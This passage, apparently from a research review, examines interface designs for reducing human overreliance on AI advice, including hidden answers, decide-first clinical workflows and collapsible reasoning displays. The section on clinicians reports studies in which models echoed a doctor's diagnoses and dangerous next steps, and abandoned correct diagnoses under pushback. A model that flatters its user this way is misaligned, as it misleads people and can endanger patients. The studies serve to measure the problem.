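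The paper does not report how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was right, or how often they accepted it when it was wrong. Without those two figures, nobody can tell whether overreliance rose, underreliance rose, or both. The invented figures below show why this matters. They use the accuracy formula from the first section and assume that people who reject an answer then solve the problem 60% of the time.

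| Invented case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score if the AI gets 5 of 10 right | Score if it gets 9 of 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 85% | 50% | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| Full trace makes people copy more | 95% | 80% | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Full trace makes people miss right answers | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Either change would produce roughly the scores that Fernandes and colleagues observed. If the full trace makes people copy more, the same interface would do no harm with a model that is right nine times out of ten, and might help slightly. If it makes people miss right answers, perhaps because they get lost in a long text and never open the answer, it would do more harm with that model than with the one in the study. The reported loss of 0.72 problems is therefore weak evidence of how the interface would affect people using an AI that is usually right.

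The score of 5 only approximates what participants saw. It comes from the researchers' own screening of the problems, whereas participants wrote their own prompts and could ask the model follow-up questions. A language model can also give different answers to the same problem, so some participants may have received more correct answers than others.

If people did copy more, that would fit Vasconcelos and her co-authors' finding that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking is easy, since a long trace makes checking harder. Fernandes and colleagues present their result as evidence against that account because they think it predicts less overreliance when explanations take more effort to read, but it seems to predict more.

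### What else differed in the full-trace group

The full-trace group differed from the other two in the model, the amount of text and whether the answer was hidden, and any of these differences could have lowered its scores.

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b were matched on total score, but one model's wrong answers may have been more convincing than the other's, and gpt-oss-20b may have written less clearly even when it was right. The full trace was also much longer. Nineteen of the 183 people in the full-trace group described it mainly as a burden, and some asked the model to shorten it, in effect making their own summary. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that the comparison between the summary and answer-only groups is cleaner because both used GPT-5. However, neither of those groups had a hidden answer.

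It is also unclear how well the button hid the answer. The paper does not mention removing the conclusion from the trace, and a model that works through five options will usually name its choice along the way, so participants who read to the end could have known the answer before clicking. After each problem, participants also had to rate how well the reasoning matched the model's final answer, which gave them a reason to reveal the answer even if they did not want help. The software logged every interaction, but the paper does not report how often people clicked the button or how long they waited first. Participants hardly mentioned the button in their comments.

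Participants also didn't have to write down a tentative answer before clicking, so they may not have thought independently during the pause. In the comments, which are a rough guide, 38 of 183 people (21%) in the full-trace group described working out their own answer and then comparing it with the model's, compared with 54 of 189 (29%) in the summary group, which had no button. The difference could be chance, and someone who mainly described being guided by the AI may also have formed a view first. Still, there is no sign that the button did what the researchers designed it to do.

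Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button makes their result conservative. They reason that it should have helped by giving people a chance to think before seeing the answer, so the full trace must be harmful enough to outweigh that help. This assumes that withholding an answer helps, which is in doubt. In the workshop report, they also suggest that the argument in the trace may lead readers towards the model's conclusion before they see it. If so, the button might have contributed to the loss.

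The payment scheme may also have mattered. Participants earned an hourly rate and expected a small bonus for estimating their own score correctly, but nothing extra for solving a problem. Someone paid this way has less reason to check a long trace than someone who will be affected by the decision.

### Leaving the answer out altogether

A stricter version of the design never reveals the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people on Prolific for a preregistered experiment with advice written by GPT-4o. Everyone answered two difficult LSAT problems and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing the advice. The experiment therefore tests withholding the AI's answer from people who have already committed to their own. Unlike Fernandes and colleagues, the researchers paid a small bonus for correct answers. They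 showed good and bad advice about equally often.

The control group saw a recommendation with a short rationale. In the "implicit answer" condition, the advice supported the same conclusion without stating it. In one LSAT problem, where helmets are optional off the road, cyclists who always wear one have fewer collisions than those who wear one only on the road, yet making helmets compulsory everywhere does not reduce collisions. Participants had to choose the statement that best explains this. The control group's advice recommended option C, that only very careful riders wear helmets when the law does not require it. The implicit version made the same point about careful riders without naming an option, so participants had to match the argument to an option themselves, which took some thought but no new reasoning.

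Bo and colleagues measured reliance by counting how often people switched to the advised answer when their first answer differed from it. The table converts their figures for the LSAT problems into the terms used here.

| Advice on LSAT problems | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with rationale | 66% | 56% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |
| Recommendation with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |

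Leaving the answer implicit reduced overreliance by 19 percentage points (p = .002). Useful reliance (switching to right advice) fell by 8 points, about one standard error, which was not significant. Under the signal detection model from the first section, acceptance of right advice would have fallen further, to about 47%, if people had only become warier. They may therefore have become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The researchers measured this as the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice. That ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.54, but the increase was not significant (p = .09). Final accuracy on the LSAT problems did not differ significantly between conditions.

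The disclaimer was a single sentence, added after the ordinary advice, that reminded people to verify the information. It hid nothing and hardly slowed anyone down, yet it was the only intervention to raise that ratio significantly (p = .04). Bo and colleagues ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this result could be due to chance. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day. Still, a disclaimer is so easy to add that any design that withholds the answer would have to outperform it.

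In the jar task, the missing answer did clear harm. GPT-4o estimated the volume of the jar and of a single bean, and the control group saw the resulting count. In the implicit version, the researchers deleted the final calculation, so people had to do the division themselves. They measured reliance by weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

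Someone who first guessed 200 chickpeas, received advice that pointed to 544 and settled on 372 would have moved halfway toward the advice, for a weight of 0.5. Bo and colleagues counted advice as helpful if it was closer to the truth than the person's first guess. The jar held 403 chickpeas, so this advice would have counted as helpful even though it was far from the true count.

When any move towards the AI's estimate counted as reliance, the implicit version reduced reliance on harmful advice from 85% to 57%, but also on helpful advice from 91% to 67%. Both drops were significant. If people had become warier but no better at judging the advice, signal detection theory would predict a fall in reliance on helpful advice to about 68%, very close to the observed 67%. When only moves of more than halfway counted, people in the implicit condition followed 45% of both the helpful and the harmful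 advice, while the control group followed 80% of the helpful advice and 61% of the harmful advice.

Bo and colleagues suggest that people who were content with their own guess did not think the division was worth the effort. Those who skipped it had no number to accept or reject, so the design in effect removed the advice for them. Others may have miscalculated, since some estimates moved away from the AI's number or well past it. People in the implicit condition spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess, and rated it as less helpful.

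The contrast between the two tasks suggests that what people must do to recover the answer matters. An LSAT reader could find the missing conclusion by reading the argument carefully, which is also how one would judge it. In the jar task, people had to divide one number by another, which doesn't show whether the model has misjudged the size of the jar. Designers who withhold an answer should therefore try to make finding it involve the same work as checking it. The two tasks also differed in subject, length of advice and how the researchers measured reliance, so this explanation needs a direct test.

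### Explanations and learning

Leaving out the recommendation may also help people learn. Krzysztof Gajos, who had worked on the meal experiment, and Lena Mamykina studied this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). They ran three experiments to measure whether people learned while making nutritional decisions with a simulated AI. The participants saw short explanations written for the study, not a language model's reasoning. Bo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that removing direct recommendations can make people engage more with a task.

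In a study by Gajos and Mamykina, people who saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing made better decisions than people without help, but learned nothing. The same happened when people chose first and saw the recommendation and explanation afterwards, although this commit-first design should have made them think. People who saw only the explanation and had to reach the decision themselves made better decisions and also learned. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that these people had to process the explanation more deeply because it was the only help they had.

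In the accuracy formula, learning raises s, the user's rate of success after rejecting an answer. Withholding the answer could therefore help later, on problems where the AI is wrong or unavailable, even if it doesn't improve the current decision. But a user can learn about nutrition from an explanation without noticing that it is faulty, and someone who studies a wrong explanation closely could learn the mistake. The results also come from cases where the answer never appeared. A user who knows that the answer is one click away has much less need to study the reasoning, and may learn as little as people who see both at once.

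### Reading first can make people less cautious

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that shows DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree of topics. Users can edit the tree and answer the model's questions about their situation before they see its response. Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a simpler interface that showed the reasoning as editable text, working through dilemmas such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food.

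Participants rated their caution when reading the final response at an average of 4.31 out of 7 with Hippo and 3.56 with the plain text, but the difference was not significant. Seven people felt more cautious after working through the tree, seven felt less cautious and two were neutral. One of the less cautious participants said that, after spending time on the reasoning, they trusted the response to reflect their feedback. Another felt able to decide without reading the response.

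Both interfaces showed the reasoning before the response, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of hiding the answer. The dilemmas also have no correct solution, so it is impossible to judge whose caution was appropriate. But the comments show how reading the reasoning first might make a person less cautious. By the time the response arrives, the reader has gone through the considerations behind it, and in Hippo has helped to shape them, so the response can look like a summary of their own thinking. The workshop report by Fernandes and colleagues raises a similar worry, that a trace can persuade readers before they reach the conclusion.

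### How to isolate the effect of a hidden answer

None of these studies compares hiding the answer at first with showing it alongside the same reasoning. The best evidence that the idea can work is the LSAT result from Bo and colleagues, where people who received an argument without a stated answer followed fewer wrong suggestions. Their jar task shows that the design can also deprive people of good advice. The lower scores in the full-trace group are a reason to be wary of long traces, but they are not good evidence against withholding the answer, because the model and the text changed too. For now, a team that hides the answer behind a button has no experimental basis for expecting fewer mistakes.

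A better experiment would use a fixed set of traces from a single model, half leading to right answers and half to wrong ones. The researchers would remove every statement of the conclusion from the traces, then ask a separate group of readers which answer each trace supports. If nearly all of these readers can identify the answer, hiding it conceals very little. If hardly any can, the design is closer to the jar task, and people may reject good advice because they can't find it.

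Participants would then see the same edited traces in one of four interfaces:

- The answer appears above the trace from the start.
- The answer appears above the trace, but participants can't continue until a set time has passed.
- The answer stays hidden until participants click a button below the trace.
- The answer stays hidden until participants have read the trace and recorded a tentative answer.

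The time limit in the second interface would match how long people in the third take before clicking. Comparing these two would then separate the effect of hiding the answer from the effect of spending longer on the page. Comparing the third with the fourth would show whether hiding the answer is enough to make people think or whether they need to commit to an answer. The software should record who opens the answer and when, and the questionnaire should not ask anything that requires opening it. A further set of problems without AI would measure how well people do alone.

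The main results should be the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, reported separately. Researchers could then estimate the effect of hiding the answer with a more reliable AI. They would still need to check that estimate, since people may read less carefully once they have learned that the AI is nearly always right.

Such a study would not need to be unusually large. Suppose each person reviews ten answers, five of them wrong, and hiding the answer reduces acceptance of wrong ones from 60% to 50%. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, about 140 people per interface would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two interfaces. Four interfaces would need about 560 people, almost exactly the number in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. Detecting a reduction of only five percentage points would take about four times as many.

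## Deciding first and then consulting the model: clinicians and diagnosis

A commit-first design makes people record their own answer before seeing the model's, whereas hiding the model's answer only gives them time to form one. In the 2021 meal experiment, deciding first did about as well as the other forcing designs, but the participants were laypeople looking at pictures of food. Doctors know much more about diagnosis, so their first judgement should be more reliable, but they may also be more reluctant to change it.

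### The trial of two workflows

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order of the doctor's and the AI's judgements with 70 American doctors, 39 of them still in specialist training. Almost all were in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and recommended up to three next steps. The AI, GPT-4 with a custom prompt, gave five ranked diagnoses with reasons, and seven next steps.

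The 43 doctors in the decide-first group worked as follows:

1. They answered every part of the case alone, using sources such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate but no AI.
2. They pasted the case and their answers into the chat.
3. The model gave its own analysis, followed by a table that compared it with the doctor's and criticised each diagnosis.
4. They could discuss the case with the model, and then had to revise or keep their answers.

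The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted in only the case, read the model's analysis and then wrote their answers. They could also ask for the comparison table and discuss the case.

Two doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before using AI | 75% |
| Doctors who decided first, after using AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
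| Model alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the model alone. By either figure, the model scored higher than both groups of doctors, but not significantly. The order made no reliable difference to the doctors' total score. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (p = .22), with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Still, the interval suggests that any benefit from deciding first would be small.

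On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026). This was one of several secondary results, and the test treated every case as independent even though each doctor contributed three or four. The true p-value is therefore probably larger. Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

The model's high score also gave the AI-first group an advantage, since copying a model that outscores its users tends to raise their scores. After doctors in the decide-first group consulted the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The paper doesn't report how often doctors accepted right and wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether deciding first reduced overreliance.

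Doctors who decided first took 688 seconds per case on average, compared with 631 in the AI-first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors, all from the decide-first group, who had not followed the instructions. The researchers made that exclusion after seeing the data.

### When the model sees the doctor's answer

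The groups differed in the model's input as well as in the order of the two judgements. In the decide-first group, the model received the doctor's answers together with the case, although its prompt included an instruction to analyse the case independently before considering them.

Everett and colleagues checked 29 of the model's analyses from each group. In the decide-first group, 48% of the analyses included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. In the AI-first group, where the model received no doctor's answers, only 3% included all three diagnoses that a decide-first doctor had given for the same case. Much of the agreement in the decide-first group therefore came from the model repeating the doctor's diagnoses, which the doctor could easily have mistaken for independent confirmation.

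Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in simulations without doctors. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each configuration analysed each case 20 times under each of three conditions: with the case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps added, or with misleading advice added. For the misleading advice, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with mistakes an inexperienced doctor might plausibly make. The prompt again asked for an independent analysis.

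With the expert's input, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain must come from copying, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, and a doctor who has already thought of it learns little from seeing it repeated. The misleading input lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall at its highest reasoning setting. Most of the configurations without a significant drop reasoned at length before answering.

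A second opinion is most useful when the doctor has missed something, and this is also when showing the model the doctor's opinion does harm. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time when it saw only the case, and 65.1% when it also saw the misleading advice. At those rates, if a doctor missed the diagnosis in 25 of 100 such cases, the model would list it in about 19 of the 25 without seeing the doctor's view and about 16 after seeing it. Both numbers are probably too high, because the cases that doctors miss in practice will often be hard for the model too.

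Models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated the misleading next steps for how much harm they could cause. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and 29.6% in more than half of them. Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1% at least once. In those runs, a doctor who had suggested the step would have seen the model recommend it too, though the simulations don't show how many doctors would have acted on it.

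The remedy is to record the doctor's first judgement without passing it to the model. Lopez and colleagues advise doctors who use easily swayed models to get the model's analysis before entering their own reasoning. Doctors can follow this advice and still decide first if the software sends the model only the case and hides its analysis until they have committed to an answer.

The software can then compare the two in a separate step, but it should keep the model's original analysis on screen, because the model may shift towards the doctor's view during the comparison. This shift is also likely in conversation. When a simulated doctor argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97.0% of the time. With reasoning on, GPT-5 did so only 5.6% to 7.3% of the time, depending on the setting, but it accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time. A model's agreement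 after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the doctor is right.

A doctor using an ordinary chatbot can reduce the problem by telling it they are unsure. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, and in three models this recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. But the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. Keeping the doctor's first judgement out of the prompt is safer, although their description of the case can still hint at what they suspect.

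Nobody appears to have compared this sealed version with an AI-first workflow among doctors. Some of the six who did not follow the trial's instructions pasted in only the case, which comes close, but they are too few for a comparison.

### Radiologists who kept their first answer

Older imaging systems avoid this problem because they analyse only the image. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI combined eight neural networks trained to classify images. It gave a likelihood for each finding and flagged those it predicted were present, but gave no reasoning. Eleven radiologists saw its output with the X-ray, and the other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it.

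The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the decide-first group. Most findings were absent from most X-rays, which made agreement easy. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of AI-first diagnoses and 65% of decide-first diagnoses agreed that it was present (p = .07 on a one-sided test). Fogliato and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI output, on the types of finding where they expected radiologists to disagree least. Because each finding was either present or absent, these figures can be converted into acceptance rates.

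| | AI first | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 96% | 94% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answers | 38% | 34% |

Overreliance was four points lower in the decide-first group, which is less than one standard error. Even if the difference is real, deciding first probably did not make the radiologists better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under the signal detection model from the first section, extra wariness alone would have lowered acceptance of right answers from 96% to about 95%, close to the 94% observed. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, so extra wariness could do little to improve accuracy. Overall accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the decide-first group.

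The decide-first radiologists revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI had initially disagreed. At the end, the decide-first group was 90% accurate, the AI was 94% accurate, and the two agreed on 89% of findings. With yes-or-no answers, one side must be right whenever they disagree, so the AI must have been right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements. A majority vote of other radiologists determined the correct answers, which makes this estimate less certain for ambiguous findings.

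Radiologists who decided first were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Many of them seem to have treated the matter as settled, although designers hope that seeing a different answer will make people reconsider. They also rated the AI as less useful. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

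These comparisons are fragile because they come from only 19 participants. Earlier experiments with laypeople also found that the order had little effect. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which predicting first slightly improved accuracy, and one of their own in which it made no difference.

### How pathologists weighed an older estimate

Experts do not always hold on to their first judgement so firmly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on screen. The AI detected and counted cells, and the display marked the cells it had found and showed example images to explain its output. This kind of output is much easier to check against the picture than a language model's argument.

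The researchers fitted a regression that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. If an expert first estimated 20% and the AI predicted 40%, the final estimate would be about 29%, ignoring the regression's small constant. Under a ten-second time limit, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts with more years of practice moved less towards the AI's prediction.

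Rosbach and colleagues counted mistakes by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 560 assessments, experts changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times when the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times when the AI was right. The AI therefore slightly worsened this yes-or-no decision, even though it brought estimates closer to the true percentage on average. The 38 changes make up 7% of all assessments, but the rate would be higher as a share of the cases in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

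In the second session, the experts saw the AI's prediction as soon as they opened each image, so that session measured reliance without a commit-first step. But after two weeks, people can judge the same image differently without any help, so some of the 38 reversals may have happened anyway, especially near the threshold. A second look could also bring an estimate closer to the truth, and therefore closer to an accurate AI's prediction, which would overstate the weight the experts gave the AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the change was ordinary inconsistency.

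The pathologists gave the AI almost as much weight as their own two-week-old estimates, whereas the radiologists rarely gave up diagnoses they had just recorded. This fits the idea that committing to an answer makes people defend it, but doesn't prove it, because the tasks differ too much. A pathologist can move an estimate a few points towards the AI's, while a radiologist has to reverse a yes or no. Experts can also discount AI without committing first. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, but using it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight.

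### First answers as a measuring instrument

Many experiments on reliance ask everyone for a first answer only so that researchers can tell whether a person followed the AI or would have given the same answer anyway. In the usual procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, the participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, describe it as widely adopted. They used it with 348 people who predicted strangers' incomes, reoffending and dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs. The advisers were simple statistical models, and GPT-4o had turned the reasons for their predictions into prose. Every participant predicted first, including those with a single adviser. All participants also answered first in Bo and colleagues' experiment on LSAT problems and in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment.

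The control group in such a study already has a commit-first design. A comparison with that group shows what a new feature adds to deciding first, which may be very different from what it would do in an ordinary chatbot. Suppose, with invented figures, that people accept wrong answers at these rates:

| | No first answer | First answer required |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | 60% | 45% |
| New forcing design | 42% | 40% |

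In ordinary use, the new design would reduce overreliance by 18 points. A study that required a first answer would find a reduction of only 5 points and would need about 13 times as many participants to detect it, so researchers could easily conclude that a useful design had failed.

Asking people to answer first can also make a design look worse than it would in ordinary use. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, for example, people without a guess of their own to fall back on would have had more reason to do the missing division.

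Measures based on switching also leave out one of the main risks of deciding first, that the AI will confirm a person's mistake. If the shopkeeper makes the same mistake as the model and reaches €96 herself, she has no reason to switch, so these measures exclude her case.

In the diagnosis trial, the 75% score for doctors without AI came from the decide-first group's initial answers, and no separate group worked without AI throughout. Doctors who expected help might have tried less hard on their first answers, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit. Some might also have improved their answers without AI, just by thinking about each case a second time. The first concern is probably minor, because doctors without AI had a median score of 74% on the same cases in an earlier trial, but the second is unresolved.

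Researchers can avoid requiring a first answer if they know which of the AI's answers are right. They can calculate overreliance and underreliance from final decisions alone, and a separate group without AI shows how often people would have reached the same answers by themselves. Comparing different people is less precise than comparing each person's answers before and after seeing the AI's. To learn whether a first answer changes the effect of another design, researchers would need to test all four combinations in the table above.

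### Independence against stubbornness

In the trial and the X-ray study, deciding first added little or no time. The larger danger is that people won't change an answer after recording it.

In the earlier example of 25 missed diagnoses, the model lists the correct diagnosis in about 19 cases if it has not seen the doctor's view, and in about 16 if it has. If doctors adopt the correct diagnosis half the time when the model lists it, hiding their first judgement from the model would correct between one and two more diagnoses. With the judgement still hidden, raising the adoption rate from half to three quarters would correct almost five more. With GPT-4o, which was much easier to mislead, hiding the judgement would correct nearly four more. These adoption rates are invented, but they show that an independent second opinion helps little if the doctor ignores it.

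Doctors in the trial seem to have been more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps changed in more than 40% of decide-first cases after the doctors consulted the model. This may be because GPT-4 gave them reasons and criticised their diagnoses, whereas the radiologists saw only likelihoods and flags. The trial also required the doctors to choose explicitly whether to revise or keep their original answers.

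Deciding first is most likely to improve accuracy when users are about as accurate as the model or have information about the case that the model lacks. Their judgement is then worth protecting, because either the user or the model may well be right when they disagree. When the model is clearly better, as it was in the trial and on the dog X-rays, the available evidence does not suggest that deciding first improves accuracy.

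## Opening the reasoning steps on request

When a user and a model disagree, the model's reasoning may show which of them is wrong. Many chat products now show that reasoning only when the user clicks to open it.

### What chat products hide

According to *Using extended thinking*, Anthropic's help page for the Claude 4 models, a timer runs while Claude reasons, and a closed "Thinking" section appears above the reply. Clicking it opens a summary of the reasoning, which Anthropic recommends reading to learn from the answer or verify it. Anthropic's developer guide, *extended thinking*, adds that a different model writes this summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that developers who build on Google's models get a summary only if they ask for one. When OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning in 2025, iClarified reported that this too was a summary.

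In early 2026, Anthropic went further and removed the reasoning from the default display of Claude Code, its programming tool, though users can restore summaries in the settings. A member of the Claude Code team who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny said that the tool hides the reasoning "since most people don't look at it", and that omitting summaries makes it respond faster. He gave no figures. None of the three companies appears to have published how often users open the reasoning, or whether they open it more often when the answer is wrong.

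Some people do read the reasoning. One programmer who replied to bcherny stops Claude whenever its reasoning heads in the wrong direction. Another has software that interrupts the model when the word "pragmatic" appears, because he has learned to expect a poor fix after it. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains about losing Gemini's full reasoning, which had exposed flaws in the user's arguments that the polite final reply played down. People who protest on forums presumably read reasoning much more keenly than average, so their comments don't show how common the habit is. Reading the reasoning can also mislead. A third programmer in the Claude Code thread has often seen confused reasoning followed by the right action, so interrupting at that point would have prevented good work.

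### An experiment with a Show/Hide button

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested a design similar to the collapsed section in a chat product. They recruited 68 people on Prolific, 60% of whom described themselves as very or extremely familiar with AI. Each person typed in six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and saw a yes-or-no answer with a rationale for each. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance, using rationales from an unnamed language model.

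One group saw the rationale together with the answer. A second group saw it after a short delay that depended on the rationale's length. A third group had to click a button labelled "Show/Hide thinking steps" to see it. In every group, half of the rationales were sound and half contained a planted flaw. Some ended with a sentence expressing certainty, some with one expressing doubt, and some with neither. After each question, participants accepted or rejected the answer and rated their trust and confidence.

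| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the response (1 to 5) | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale shown at once | 89% | 3.92 | 5.66 |
| Rationale after a delay | 95% | 3.91 | 5.60 |
| Rationale behind a button | 88% | 4.03 | 5.59 |
| Sound rationale | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| Model expresses certainty | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No statement about certainty | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
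| Model expresses doubt | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

The format of the reasoning had no significant effect on any measure, but flawed rationales and expressions of doubt significantly reduced acceptance, trust and confidence. Sun and colleagues conclude that people were more sensitive to how reliable the reasoning was than to how it appeared.

The experiment can't support that comparison, because it measured the effect of flawed rationales much more precisely than the effect of format. Every participant saw both sound and flawed rationales, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to the two. But each participant saw only one format, which left 22 or 23 people per group. Judging by the variation the paper reports, acceptance with the button could plausibly be about ten points higher or lower than with immediate display. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between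 these two formats only if it was about 15 points or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. By comparison, the significant effect of a flawed rationale was 8 points, and the gap between the delay and the button was 7.

The paper also doesn't report how many people clicked the button. The statement about certainty came at the end of the rationale, so anyone who left the rationale closed saw neither the statement nor the planted flaw. If many people left it closed, flaws and expressions of doubt should have affected this group less than the others, but Sun and colleagues report these effects only for all three groups together. Participants probably opened the rationale more often than chat users would. After each question they had to say whether the rationale was correct and matched the answer, so from the second question on they knew they would be asked about it.

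A more basic limitation is that the answers were probably all correct. In the Miami example, the answer is "no" in both versions. The flawed rationale places Miami in California, but then notes that the city is on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. Sun and colleagues took the questions and answers from a public dataset, wrote a sound and a flawed rationale for each, and describe the response in each trial as fixed, though they don't explicitly say that every answer was correct. One participant also noticed reasoning that seemed inconsistent although the model apparently reached the correct answer.

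If all the answers were correct, every rejection was a mistake, and the experiment measured underreliance. Underreliance rose from 6% with sound rationales to 14% with flawed ones, and reached 16% when the model expressed doubt. People who rejected an answer because of a flawed rationale had noticed a real fault but wrongly concluded that the answer was wrong too. In such a study, leaving a flawed rationale closed can only help, because opening it could only give the user a reason to reject a correct answer. When the answer is wrong, the flaw might be the user's only warning. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether a Show/Hide button affects overreliance.

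The questions may also have been too easy to show much effect from the reasoning or its format. Sun and colleagues avoided specialised topics, and someone who already knows where Miami is can accept the answer without reading the rationale. This would explain why acceptance was high in all formats and why even absurd reasoning reduced it by only 8 points.

In written comments, participants said they used the rationales to check the model's logic, and some asked for a summary that they could expand into the full reasoning. Sun and colleagues recommend this design, partly because it might discourage people from skimming and then accepting the answer, but they didn't test it. What people ask for is a poor guide to what helps them catch errors. In Lim and colleagues' study, for example, the plan format was popular but error-prone. Sun and colleagues also claim that flawed rationales reduced trust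 more than showing no rationale, but they couldn't compare the two because every group saw rationales.

### Reading one step at a time

A display can also reveal the reasoning in pieces, so that users open each step when they are ready for it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this in classrooms with 125 students from two American universities. The students reviewed solutions to school maths problems, each four to seven steps long, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had converted into one of four formats:

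- Plain text showed the problem, all the steps and the answer on one page.
- Stepped text showed one step at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back.
- Pseudo-code turned each step into a line resembling a computer program, with playback controls.
- A graph linked the quantities in the problem by arrows, again one step at a time.

Each student used a single format for ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

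| | Correct judgements | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures, although the results for stepped text were only just significant (p = .047 for judgements and .045 for finding the faulty step). The interactive formats did not differ significantly in the accuracy of judgements. They were slightly faster than plain text, but no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same statistic for its overall tests of judgements, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, so its claim of a significant overall difference in time is unreliable.

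Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. A format could therefore raise scores just by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, giving about 31 judgements of correct solutions per format, so the experiment provides very little evidence on whether students rejected good reasoning. The improvement in finding the faulty step is better evidence that the interactive formats helped students check the reasoning. Students had to pick that step out from at least four, so suspicion alone can't explain the improvement.

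It is less clear that stepping was responsible, because all three interactive formats also kept the problem visible in a second panel, summarised its main quantities, and gave each variable its own colour. Plain text had none of these aids. With them, a student may notice that a step uses 12 tiles instead of the problem's 10, whether or not the other steps are visible. To measure the effect of stepping, Zhou and colleagues would have needed a version with the same panels, summary and colours but with all the steps shown at once.

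The pseudo-code format was the only one that did not show the reasoning one step at a time, yet students who used it did about as well as those who read the text in steps. This suggests that the layout could account for most of the gain, but code and prose differ in other ways, and some students may have found a line of code easier to check than a sentence.

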